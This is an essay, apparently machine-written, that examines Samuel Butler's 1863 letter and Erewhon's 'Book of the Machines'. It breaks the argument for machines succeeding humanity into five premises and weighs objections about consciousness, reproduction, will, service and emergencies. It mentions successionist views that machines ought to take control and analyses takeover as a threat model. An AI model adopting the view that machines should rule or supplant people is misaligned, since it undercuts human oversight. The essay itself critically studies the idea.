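# Machines as Successors to Humanity: The Argument from Samuel Butler to Superintelligence

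## What does it mean to say that machines could succeed humanity?

Machine succession means that machines replace humans as the beings that decide what happens on Earth. The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that Samuel Butler wrote under the pen name Cellarius. Butler was a young Englishman farming sheep in the colony, and he later became known as a novelist. In the letter, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he said he had often heard people debate what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth". He answered that people were making it themselves, by improving their machines a little every day.

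Butler's "supremacy" is close to what a modern writer might call human primacy, the present state in which humans have more control over the future than any other kind of being. Succession would end human primacy but not necessarily the human species, and Butler expected people to live on. Novelists and then some of the first computer scientists took up his argument, and versions of it now appear in debates about superintelligence, a machine intellect far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Disagreements about the argument are often hard to follow, partly because "machines will take over" can mean several things, and partly because the claim rests on several assumptions that people can accept or reject separately.

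### Selection and the steam governor

Butler took his idea of how change happens from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Darwin observed that plants and animals produce far more young than can survive. The young differ slightly from one another, and those whose differences help them to live and breed tend to pass those differences on. Over many generations this process, natural selection, changes species and gives rise to new ones.

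Darwin chose the name "natural selection" to mark a likeness to what breeders do. In artificial selection, people decide which variants to keep, as when a farmer improves a flock by culling the poorer sheep. Butler knew this practice at first hand, and in a dialogue on Darwin that he wrote for the *Press* in December 1862, famine culls the settlers' cats much as a farmer culls sheep. The two processes differ in who benefits. "Man selects only for his own good," Darwin wrote, whereas natural selection preserves what is useful to the animal itself. In Butler's letter, machines are selected for people's benefit, as sheep are. He thought usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People rebuild and improve the designs that serve them, and designs that serve nobody disappear.

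Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, observed in *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* (1858) that domestic breeding produces animals that could not survive in the wild, such as poodles and short-legged sheep. Machines that people select for their own purposes might likewise stay helpless. But buyers will pay for an engine that needs less watching, which they do not look for in a poodle, so their choices could make machines more independent.

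The steam engine's governor is the Victorian example. James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), defined a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform. In the usual design, the engine turned an upright spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and levers connected to them partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. When the engine ran too slowly, the balls sank and the valve opened. Without a governor, an attendant had to work the valve by hand, and attendants seldom had the vigilance or skill for it. According to the Science Museum Group's page on the *Rotative Steam Engine by Boulton and Watt, 1788*, that engine was the first with a centrifugal governor. By 1868 England had more than 75,000 governors, according to *Feedback Control*, university lecture slides on the subject.

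Butler wrote of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that people were building into machines, and he expected it to become for machines what intellect is for humans. He did not mention the governor by name, but it makes his idea more plausible because it had replaced a small piece of human judgement. The engineer still chose the speed that the governor held, which shows how far machines had to go in 1863.

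### Five outcomes

"Takeover" often refers to any of five outcomes: machines surpass humans in ability, humans depend on machines, machines rule humans, humans die out, or humans choose to hand over to machines. Each of the first four can happen without the next.

A recent case of a machine surpassing humans in ability comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof within a day. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times,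 2026) reports that no human yet fully understands it, and that Alpöge has said Claude often "outpaced" him.

Yet mathematicians could go on working if Claude disappeared tomorrow. They managed for 167 years without the proof, and they are now reading a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Machines may also surpass people in one field but not in others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

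People depend on machines to the extent that they would be harmed if the machines stopped. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground while one vast Machine supplies their bodily needs, until its repair system breaks down and their world ends with it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) includes the story in its survey of early writing about evolving machines. But people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as an example from Butler himself shows. If every animal in Great Britain except man were to die, and foreign trade ceased at the same time, the loss of human life would be fearful. The British depend on animals in this sense, but animals do not govern them.

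Machines would rule people if they made the decisions that settle how people live. Butler foresaw this and thought it might be comfortable. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", with good food and, on the whole, kind treatment. Horses and dogs have not died out under human rule, and some breeds depend on it to survive. Wallace thought that racehorses or a ploughman's team turned loose on the pampas would probably soon become extinct unless their descendants reverted to something like the wild type.

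A species can also die out when no other species rules it. Butler's dialogue of 1862 mentions the New Zealand quail, which were plentiful until cats arrived with European settlers and ate most of them. The cats could have wiped out the quail without ruling them or needing their consent.

People can choose to hand authority to machines for reasons that have little to do with machines being more capable. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a "virtual minister" for public procurement. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, published by MIR Online, recounts that the software began as an assistant for citizens using the government's online services. Rama praised its speed with data, but he also argued that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, which mattered in what he called a country of cousins. His opponents asked whom the police would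 arrest if the minister made a mistake.

The handover was smaller than Diella's title suggested. Rama said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, El País reported in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). When he presented a new system for central purchasing, he again said that technology would support every step but humans would still make the decisions, according to the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. If the government had given Diella the power to award contracts, that would have been a handover by choice in one office of one state, and it would not have required a superhuman machine.

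Machines would clearly succeed humanity if they ruled people, or if people chose to hand them control of everything that matters. Being surpassed by machines or becoming dependent on them is at most a step towards succession. Human extinction counts as succession only if machines are left to decide what happens afterwards. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin also describe, this happens through no fault of the machines. Invaders from another solar system wipe out the human race, and a machine descended from those that people built defeats the invaders and inherits the Earth.

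### The argument in five premises

Butler did not set out his case as a list. Laid out in full, the argument for succession needs five premises:

1. *No ceiling*: nothing limits machines to human ability.
2. *Speed*: machines improve faster than people do.
3. *Incentive*: people gain by improving machines.
4. *Control follows ability*: the ablest beings end up deciding what happens.
5. *No way back*: by the time people want to stop or reverse the process, they cannot.

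The argument that machines will surpass people has three premises: machine ability has no ceiling, machines improve quickly, and people have an incentive to keep improving them. A fourth premise, that control follows ability, implies that machines would then rule people. A fifth, that there is no way back, rules out the objection that people would notice and stop them.

The fullest statement of the premise that machines have no ceiling is in *The Book of the Machines*, the chapters of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) that develop the letter. Their fictional author argues that the slight consciousness of present machines does not show that later ones will be equally limited, since molluscs have little consciousness either, yet more conscious animals evolved. Butler had defended Darwin in the same way ten years earlier, arguing that anyone who denies that small variations can add up to a large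 difference must show where the limit lies. This shifts the burden of proof but does not prove that there is no limit, because one may exist that nobody can yet locate. Machines may well have a ceiling, but the argument still holds if that ceiling is some way above the human one.

To argue that machines improve faster than people, *The Book of the Machines* compares two stretches of time. It supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and contrasts this with how far machines have come in the last thousand. Its fictional author sees no prospect of a matching advance in human powers. Even a machine that starts far behind could catch up fairly soon. If it has a thousandth of a person's ability at some task, and its ability doubles every ten years while the person's stays the same, it draws level after about ten doublings, or a century. Starting from a millionth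 adds only another century. The calculation assumes that the doublings continue and that ability at the task can be measured on a single scale. If each gain is smaller than the last, a machine can improve faster than people forever and never catch up, so the argument also needs the premise that no ceiling keeps machines below human ability.

The improvement should continue because people have an incentive to improve machines. Butler jokes in his letter that people would like nothing better than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", because "man's interest lies in that direction". The claim is more careful in a passage of *Erewhon* that Taylor and Dorin quote, where man "at present believes" that his interest lies there. The qualification matters because a manufacturer who improves an engine profits soon, while any loss of human primacy would come later and fall on everybody.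 Improvement can therefore go on even among people who dislike where it leads. But few people would buy an engine that ignored its owner. People gain from abler machines as long as those machines remain useful to them, so incentive is a much better reason to expect machines to become abler than to expect people to lose control of them.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that control follows ability, which Butler's letter does little to defend. He predicts that humans will be inferior in power and self-control, then compares them to horses and dogs as though inferiority were enough to make them subordinate. Human rule over animals is evidence for the premise, since people do not rule horses by superior strength. But people often direct those who are abler than they are. Alpöge, for example, chose the Riemann project's approach even though the model he was directing outpaced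 him. *The Book of the Machines* considers whether people might stay in charge through their moral influence over machines, and rejects the idea on the ground that a machine's moral sense would never be safe to trust. That is a reason for worry, but an argument for the premise would have to explain how greater ability turns into control when the abler party starts out as someone's property.

"No way back" covers two situations. People may be unable to stop improving machines before succession, because too much already depends on them. They may also be unable to recover afterwards, just as Wallace's plough horses could not have returned to the wild. Butler's letter is about the first situation. He wrote that if destroying the machines is impossible under present conditions, this proves that "the mischief is already done". *Erewhon* is a little more hopeful. Its fictional author wants the advance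 of machines "checked while we can still check it", and elsewhere calls this a duty, which suggests there is still time to do it.

### Prediction and judgement

All five premises concern what will happen, not whether it would be good, so the argument can at most support a prediction. A judgement about whether succession should happen requires separate reasons.

Butler's letter contains both a prediction and a judgement. He predicts that machine supremacy is "simply a question of time", and in the next paragraph he calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He could have held either view without the other. Campbell's last two humans face the same prospect and find comfort in it, because the machines will go on. Successionists also make a judgement. They hold that machines ought to succeed humanity, or that it would be good if suitable ones did, and they could consistently doubt that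 this will ever happen.

Someone can predict that machines will succeed humanity without recommending it, just as a doctor can expect a patient to die without recommending it. But a prediction can easily slide into a judgement. In Butler's dialogue of 1862, the defender of Darwin tells a squeamish friend that if struggle is the law of nature, one had better face the fact and adapt to it. Applied to machines, the same advice would turn a forecast into a recommendation to submit.

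People's judgements about whether succession would be good can, however, affect whether it happens. A prediction of succession, unlike one of an eclipse, is partly a prediction about what people will do, and people act on their judgements. If enough of them thought succession bad and stopped improving machines despite the incentive to continue, the prediction would fail, unless it was already too late to turn back. Butler's call to destroy every machine makes sense only if his readers could still prevent succession, though a few lines later he allowed that they might already be unable to.

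## What did Samuel Butler argue in 1863, and was he serious?

Butler was 27 when the *Press* printed his letter. He told Darwin in 1865 that he had wanted to study art after finding that he "could not conscientiously take orders" as a clergyman. His father disapproved so strongly that he gave up the idea and emigrated. He sailed from England in October 1859, around the time the *Origin* came out. By late 1860 he had set up a sheep run named Mesopotamia, about 90 miles from Christchurch, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines. He wrote the letter in that district.

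Butler read the *Origin* soon after it reached the colony, and his dialogue of December 1862 started a dispute. In January the *Press* ran an unsigned leading article on Darwin's theories, which opened with a remark about modern authors reproducing ancient paradoxes. Butler believed the Bishop of Wellington had written it, and replied in February as "A.M.". The correspondence continued until 22 June, nine days after the letter about machines. Readers of that letter had therefore been following an argument about Darwin for six months. Butler also understood the theory. Darwin came across the dialogue without knowing who had written it, and sent it to a magazine editor because it gave "so clear and accurate a view" of his ideas.

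Butler used the pen name Cellarius, a Latinised form of his own name according to Primrose (1960) in *Butler And Mesopotamia*. It was the third time in six months that he had hidden his identity, after the anonymous dialogue and "A.M."

### From the lever to the successor

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler traced simple machines such as the wedge, the screw and the pulley back to the lever, which plays the part of the common ancestor in Darwin's theory. He then pointed to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. Butler observed that machines had advanced in "gigantic strides" while plants and animals progressed slowly. This is his argument for the premise of speed. It works well for human bodies but less well for human knowledge, which can also grow quickly. The engineers of the *Great Eastern* knew far more than the first people to use a lever.

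Naturalists of the time sorted the world into mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and Butler added a mechanical one. He argued that the vegetable kingdom had developed slowly from the mineral, that the animal kingdom had followed, and that the mechanical kingdom was now emerging. Later ages would see its present members as "antediluvian prototypes", forms from before the Flood. Butler assumes that there is no limit to how far machines can develop. The rise of new kingdoms in the past does not show that this one will develop as far as the animal kingdom did, let alone further. Butler did not even repeat the burden-of-proof argument from his dialogue.

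Butler said he knew too little about natural history or machinery to classify machines into genera and species, but he offered some evidence that they descend from earlier forms. Darwin had argued that a shrunken, useless organ shows that a species descends from one that used it. Butler's example, in a footnote, is the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat foot there so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. The foot had since shrunk to a knob with no purpose.

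Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection is faster, though less sure, than natural selection. This is the only reason he gives for how quickly machines develop, and it is a good one. A designer can drop a useless part from the next model, whereas a species may carry one for thousands of generations. But it also weakens the likeness to Darwin's theory, because a designer can foresee what buyers will want, and natural selection involves no foresight.

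Butler next used the watch to show that machines can shrink as they improve. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, much as some living vertebrates descend from far larger early ones. Butler thought that watches might one day replace clocks entirely, and that clocks would then become extinct "like the earlier saurians". On his account, a kind of machine dies out when something else does its job better and people stop making it.

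Butler turned to the question of humanity's successor only after this, and described a self-regulating power that would serve machines as intellect serves people. If that power did the work of intellect, the objection that no machine can really think would not be enough to refute him. His next step is much weaker. He wrote that "in the course of ages" people would find themselves the inferior race. But an engine that adjusts its own valve is very far from surpassing its makers, and Butler offered only the passage of time to explain how machines would get from one to the other.

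He then describes the successors, and here he does give them minds. They will feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and no guilty conscience will trouble them. Part of the list comes from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. People will look up to them as models of everything the wisest human could aim at. Butler does not mention that a being without ambition, whose spirit "knows no wants", has no obvious reason to rule anybody. If such machines end up supreme, it must be because of what people do. This fits Butler's description of people as "patient slaves" who find it in their own interest to serve the machines.

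### Horses, dogs and sheep

Butler gives two reasons to expect that machines would treat people kindly once they ruled people as people rule horses and dogs. First, people on the whole treat their own animals kindly and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. Second, machines would depend on people as much as people depend on animals. They could not eat people as people eat sheep, but they would need people to fuel and repair them, to scrap the worn-out ones for parts, and above all to build new ones.

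The first reason is weaker than it looks, and Butler, as a sheep farmer, was well placed to see why. He claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, presumably because so many of them would not otherwise exist. His main comparison is with the horse and the dog. Sheep would have made it much less comfortable, because a farmer who depends on a flock takes care of it but still culls the poorer sheep and sends others to the butcher. This dependence gives him a reason to keep the species going and to keep its members healthy while they are useful, but it gives an individual animal very little protection.

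The second reason is temporary by Butler's own account, since machines are "entirely dependent upon man" to continue their species only until they develop reproductive organs. He thought that day was remote, and joked that "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" among machines were hard to imagine. But he also noted that people were already using machinery to make machinery, and that they had every reason to want more of it. This is his brief argument for the premise of incentive. It also undermines his reassurance, because the improvement people want most would end machines' dependence on people.

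Butler does not say what would happen to people after that. He says that man "will continue to exist, nay even to improve", but he bases this on the machines' need for human services. Machines that could reproduce might still need people for feeding and repairs, though presumably other machines could take over that work. His account of clocks and watches suggests that people could die out once machines had no further use for them, just as clocks die out when people no longer need them. Butler could have avoided this conclusion by arguing that machines would value people for their own sake, as some owners value an old dog, but he did not.

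Butler's comparison with domestication rests on the premise that control follows ability, and his only further evidence for that premise is that people were already serving machines. Every day, he wrote, more men were "bound down as slaves to tend them", and more were devoting their lives to developing them. A stoker had to work at the engine's pace, but he took his orders from its owner, and tending a machine is different from obeying it. Butler himself told Darwin that he had "worked like a common servant" on his sheep run, but that work gave the sheep no authority over him.

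In the last lines, Butler introduces the premise that there is no way back. He argues that if people cannot destroy the machines, this proves they are already enslaved. The argument is unsound, because being unable to destroy the machines would show only that people depend on them.

### Was Butler the first?

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, lists Butler's 1863 letter as a statement that machine intelligence is an existential risk to humanity. That description needs some qualifying, because Butler expected people to survive and even to be better off. Several parts of his argument had also already appeared in print.

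Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote about machine life and machine reproduction in his 1844 novel *Coningsby*, 19 years before Butler. In a passage on industrial Manchester that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes, the narrator asks why a machine should not be called alive, since it breathes and moves and seems to have a voice. He adds that the sight of "machines making machines" fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". But the quoted passage leaves that speculation to the reader, and does not describe a process of selection or a successor to humanity.

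*The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, a religious periodical in Michigan, came closer in 1847. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* attributes the remark to the periodical's editor, R. Thornton, and quotes it as a warning that calculating machines would do "incalculable injury" in schools. The fuller text shows that this warning came from the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, whose report the periodical was passing on. He had seen a man demonstrating a crank-operated calculator while traveling to Cincinnati. A comment after his report raises the question of whether such machines, when more perfect, "may not think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas beyond any human mind.

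If Thornton wrote the 1847 comment, he imagined something missing from Butler's letter, a machine that works out its own improvements and surpasses human thought as a result. Butler's machines improve because people improve them, or at most because people one day give them the means to breed. But the comment is a single sentence, a question with an exclamation mark, prompted by a device that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Thornton gave no reason to expect a self-improving machine and did not suggest that it would rule anyone.

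Butler was not the first to compare inventions with species either. In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin, explained natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic* by imagining boats that could have offspring. Their owners would keep the best sort for each use, and the first simple boat would give rise to skiffs, sloops and other kinds, while the intermediate forms died out. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests that this may be the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Butler reversed the comparison by using nature to predict something about machines, which requires a much stronger analogy than Gray needed for his explanation.

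In 1863 Butler seems to have been the first to combine Disraeli's subject with Gray's comparison, probably without having either in mind, and to conclude that people are producing the beings that will replace them in charge of the Earth. Taylor and Dorin found no discussion from before the 1860s of machines that both reproduce and evolve, but they searched mainly in English, so an earlier case in another language could still turn up.

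### Was he joking?

Much of the letter is plainly comic. Butler says a "learned brother philosopher" questioned him about the organs of his tobacco pipe, and he ends by presenting his discovery "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society. He had just been admiring watches, so it is hard to believe he wanted to smash them all. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that the novelist E. M. Forster, whom Butler influenced, called him "a master of the oblique" and said his method was to mix the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

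The best evidence about Butler's intentions comes from 1872. By then he had reworked the 1863 letter into the machine chapters of *Erewhon*, and some reviewers took those chapters as an attack on Darwin. On 11 May, Butler wrote to Darwin that the theory that machines would supplant the human race was "obviously absurd", and that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". He said he was sorry that critics thought he was laughing at the *Origin*, a book for which he could "never be sufficiently grateful".

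He did admit to a different target in *Erewhon*, *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler. He wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. The bishop had argued that God's government as the Bible describes it resembles the order people observe in nature, as part of a case that both have the same author. Samuel Butler thought he could parody this reasoning by using it to prove something ridiculous. He kept the target hidden because *Erewhon* already contained as much heterodoxy as he dared to publish, and because he thought the chapters were funnier and more plausible without an explanation. Telling Darwin this was slightly awkward, because Darwin had put a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*.

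In his preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler publicly denied that he had meant to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He called the chapters on machines an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that they might be aimed at a book he declined to name. In a letter to Darwin of 30 May 1872, shortly before the edition appeared, Butler said that the new preface would set him straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

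This testimony may not be fully reliable. Butler was recalling his state of mind nine years earlier, and he was writing to a man whose good opinion he wanted and whom he visited about a week later. A writer in that position might well play down an idea he had once half believed. Butler had also put a lot of work into the joke, rewriting it for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. *Babbage Meets Darwin* even assumes that the machine passages in *Erewhon* represent Butler's own thinking, because they grew out of his earlier essays.

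That assumption is hard to reconcile with the letter of May 1872, and harder still with Butler's preface of 1901. There he recalled a second article for the *Press* that treated machines "from a different point of view", and said this view led him to a theory of life that he believed to be "quite sound". He had no reviewers to placate by then, and he made no such claim for the letter of 1863. So when he was serious about machines, he had a different idea in mind. Most likely, he was serious about Darwin in 1863, enjoyed seeing how far he could stretch Darwin's reasoning, and did not expect machines to rule anybody. Butler probably thought of the bishop later, since he connects him only with *Erewhon*.

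Whether Butler was serious doesn't affect whether his argument is sound, which depends on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Sincerity matters when readers have to take a writer's word for something, but Butler didn't ask them to. He said in the letter that he knew too little about machinery or natural history, and his readers could check most of what he cited, such as the growth of steam power and the number of people who worked with engines.

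His charge of misused analogy, however, is a criticism of the reasoning and could be correct whoever made it. It can be tested by removing the letter's biological language. Without "kingdom", "race" and "offspring", Butler still observes that people improve machines because they profit from doing so, that machines improve much faster than human bodies change, and that machines are taking over the work of regulating themselves. These observations don't depend on a comparison with animals, but his prediction that people will end up like horses and dogs does, because he gives little other reason to think that superior machines would rule.

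## How did Butler answer the objections in Erewhon?

In his 1863 letter, Butler gave little thought to objections. In *Erewhon*, published anonymously at the end of March 1872, he answered them at length, though not in his own voice. The novel's narrator is an English traveller who crosses the mountains of an unnamed colony and finds a country that has given up nearly all its machinery. In chapter 9 of Project Gutenberg's text, he learns that the country's engineering was once far ahead of Europe's, and that a learned professor then wrote a book proving that machines would supplant the human race. The traveller says the professor's "reasoning, or unreasoning", convinced the country.

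The professor's subject was hypothetics, the main study at the universities, which Butler calls the Colleges of Unreason. In *The Colleges of Unreason* (Standard Ebooks), an expert on old machines gives the traveller a reprint of the professor's book. The traveller's English summary of it fills chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines". He warns that he has probably made errors because he doesn't know the technical terms. He also says the revolution that followed the book happened five hundred years ago, though in chapter 9 he dated the book itself to about four hundred years ago. Butler admitted in his second preface that the novel contained inconsistencies, and blamed them chiefly on the Erewhonians.

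The frame story lets Butler drop an argument whenever it becomes difficult. At one point the professor asks whether thought might be nothing more than the movement of molecules, a hard question on which his case partly depends. The traveller then finds him so obscure that he stops translating, and when he can follow again the professor has "changed his ground". The traveller also does not endorse what he translates. In a footnote he promises to collect stories of engines that play tricks on strangers, "not as believing in the Erewhonian Professor's theory" but because the subject interests him.

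The professor considers five objections: that machines are not conscious, that they cannot reproduce, that they have no will of their own, that they only serve people, and that they cope badly with emergencies. (Another Erewhonian writer replied that machines are really extra human limbs, which is a different kind of objection.)

### Consciousness

The professor begins with the early Earth, a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust. A person who knew no science and saw it then would have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it, and would have been wrong. Consciousness was once new, so our failure to detect it in machines today does not show that it will never appear in them.

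This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that consciousness cannot arise where there was none before, but it does not make conscious machines likely. The Moon was once hot too, and no thinking creatures have arisen there. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, makes a different criticism. He thinks the professor denies that nature works the same way at all times, an assumption science relies on. But the professor's argument only requires the same laws of nature to produce new results. The first snow fell on Earth under the same laws as before, and someone who had only ever seen steam might not have predicted it.

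The professor next turns to plants. One kind closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop or a piece of stick. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. "If this is unconsciousness, where is the use of consciousness?" he asks. He answers the objection that light and heat merely act on the potato's chemistry by suggesting that human sensations may be chemical and mechanical too.

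Atmore thinks the potato is a deliberate absurdity that Butler used to mock people who infer a conscious purpose from useful behaviour. He also mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would find it useful to describe the potato as having a problem to solve, how to reach the light, even though it is not aware of any problem. This would help the sceptic, because if Dennett is right, purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness in potatoes or engines.

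The professor uses these examples to build a dilemma. If actions that look purely mechanical contain some trace of consciousness, the more advanced machines may already have a trace of it. If they contain none, and evolution is true, then human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones too.

The second half of the dilemma is much stronger than the first. A sceptic who accepts evolution cannot rule out conscious machines merely because present machines are not conscious. The first half is a hasty inference, since a trace of consciousness in a potato would not show that a steam engine has any. Neither half addresses the possibility that consciousness needs living tissue, or something else that engineers cannot build. Atmore notes that some modern philosophers think consciousness is something beyond its physical basis, and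 that others think no circuit could reproduce the physical processes behind it. On views like these, evolution might have produced conscious animals even though no engineer could produce a conscious machine.

The professor could also have asked why the objection matters, since a machine might not need to feel anything to rule.

### Reproduction

In 1863 Butler had thought that machines were a long way from being able to reproduce. The professor argues that they have already begun. He grants that nobody will see two steam engines with their young playing outside the shed, but he counts any system for reproduction as a reproductive system, and machines already help to make nearly all other machines.

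People set those other machines to work. The professor replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, the Victorian name for the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people might be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. Darwin had used the same plant in the *Origin* to show how one species can depend on another.

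The clover example answers the claim that machines do not reproduce at all, but it is less alarming than the professor needs. In New Zealand, where Butler had farmed, red clover set very little seed until settlers brought in bumblebees from England in 1885. A species that cannot breed without another's help is vulnerable, and it would be more so if its helper could understand the arrangement and withdraw from it. People, unlike bees, could do this by refusing to build more engines.

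A sceptic might also object that machines do not reproduce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The professor answers that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", and that people are wrong to think of it as one thing. He says that each part of a steam engine has its own special breeders, and another department puts the parts together. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as collective reproduction by a mixed group of machines, rather than by a single machine that copies itself. The professor compares it to ants and bees, most of which never breed although their colonies continue.

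This is probably the most original idea in the three chapters. It means a sceptic cannot settle the matter by pointing out that no steam engine has ever built another. But it also shows how much machines would have to do before they could manage without people. They would need to mine the ore and coal, smelt the metal, make every part, and assemble and repair the engines. If machines did all but one of the necessary jobs and nobody did the last, there would be no new engines. The professor's only reason for expecting machines to take over every job is that people profit each time a machine takes over one.

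He also says little about what machines inherit. Unlike a lamb, which resembles its parents because of something it received from them, a new engine cylinder resembles the last one because an engineer used the same drawing for both. Engineers pass improvements from one generation of machines to the next through drawings and what they remember, so even if people were no longer needed in the workshop, they could still decide what the next engine would be like.

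### The engine driver's will

One objection is that even if a steam engine has strength of its own, it has no will of its own. The professor replies that people have none either, and he compares the engine with its driver. Once steam is up, the engine has to run, while the driver can apparently stop it whenever he likes. But he only stops at places other people have chosen, or when something is blocking the line. He obeys the railway company because it provides his food and warmth, just as the engine runs because someone feeds it coal. Even a decision to stop the train on a whim would have causes.

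This rests on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Atmore compares the passage with an 1814 essay by the French physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object. Such an intellect would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as clearly as the past.

If determinism is true, free will in this sense does not separate people from engines, but it does not separate them from stones either, and nobody expects to be governed by stones. People and engines still differ in their aims. The driver wants to feed his family and will change what he does to manage it. He may look for another job if the company cuts his wages, whereas an engine that runs short of coal just stops. The professor admits that the driver is conscious of his wants and the engine apparently is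 not, but he calls this difference temporary and refers back to his earlier argument about consciousness, which showed only that conscious machines are possible.

Elsewhere Butler hints that machines do have something like a will, because neglected machines turn "churlish" and refuse to work, or smash themselves and everyone within reach. Atmore reasonably finds this inconsistent with the passage about the driver, but adds that Butler was writing satire and joking about how closely a machine's failings resemble a person's.

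Butler did not want readers to draw moral lessons from determinism. Some people whose opinions he respected thought he had denied that people are responsible for their actions. He replied in his second preface that anyone who denies responsibility is "an enemy who deserves no quarter". He and the professor could both be right only if people can be responsible for choices that have causes. Many philosophers believe they can, but the professor does not discuss the question.

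### Servants and masters

The most natural objection is that machines only serve people. As the professor presents it, however well machines come to hear and speak, they will do so for people's benefit, and a machine that stops being useful will disappear. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," and gives two reasons, competition and dependence.

Natural selection works on animals because they struggle with one another. Machines cannot struggle, so people compete on their behalf. An owner who replaces old machines with better ones prospers, and one who neglects his machines falls behind his rivals. A weaver in the 1830s who disliked power looms could keep his handloom, but his cloth would not sell for enough to live on. Each owner therefore has to keep improving machines whether or not he likes where this is leading. Modern selection arguments develop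 this point much further.

To show how much people depend on machines, the professor imagines that every machine, including knives and clothes, vanished overnight, along with all knowledge of how to make more. He thinks humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few individuals who would soon be worse off than monkeys. This exaggerates the problem, since nobody was proposing to give up clothing. His argument about steam alone is stronger. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, and suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without providing more food.

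The professor explains why individuals cannot easily stop, which Butler's letter had not done. His explanation does not rely on machines being alive, conscious or wilful. It is by far the best of his five replies, and it supports the premises about incentive and about there being no way back.

The professor's argument does not show that machines will come to rule the people they serve. When a handloom weaver loses his living, he loses it to a mill owner, who decides what to do with the profits. People can also depend on something without being ruled by it. The professor says that the air people breathe is hardly more necessary to their lives than machines are to civilisation, but people are not ruled by air.

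He also points to the "army of servants" that tends and supplies machines, including stokers, miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships. He suspects that more people now tend machines than tend other people. This shows how important machines had become, but a machine that needs so many people to run it is far from independent. If machines were on their way to replacing people, we would expect each engine to need fewer attendants over time.

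The professor explains well why people might not notice if control passed to machines. He expects the change to be so gradual that it never offends their sense of what they are due. Some of his countrymen are content with that future, but he finds it horrifying and hopes that enough people will share his horror to stop it.

### Emergencies

By this stage the professor thinks that people and machines differ more in degree than in kind, though he admits that some differences in kind remain. One difference he takes seriously is that an animal is better prepared for the unexpected. A machine may be stronger and more accurate than any human being within its narrow range, but he says that when something disturbs its normal working, it can go from bad to worse like a lunatic.

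He answers that machines are still in their infancy. An oyster is ready only for the emergencies that oysters usually meet, and people often die because they could not adapt. Meanwhile, engineers keep adding devices that help machines to cope. Butler's examples here are the steam governor, self-oiling engines and the buffers on railway carriages. The professor asks the reader to imagine a hundred thousand years of such improvements.

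The oyster is a fair reminder that nothing is ready for everything. But in each of the professor's examples of machines, an engineer foresaw the trouble and built a device to deal with it. If the bridge ahead had collapsed, a governor would keep the engine at its set speed, while a driver would stop even if nobody had ever told him what to do about a missing bridge. A machine with a thousand such devices could handle a thousand kinds of trouble and still be helpless in one that nobody had foreseen. Enough of these devices might eventually add up to a general ability to cope, or engineers might find some other way to produce it, but the only reason the professor gives for thinking so is the length of time available.

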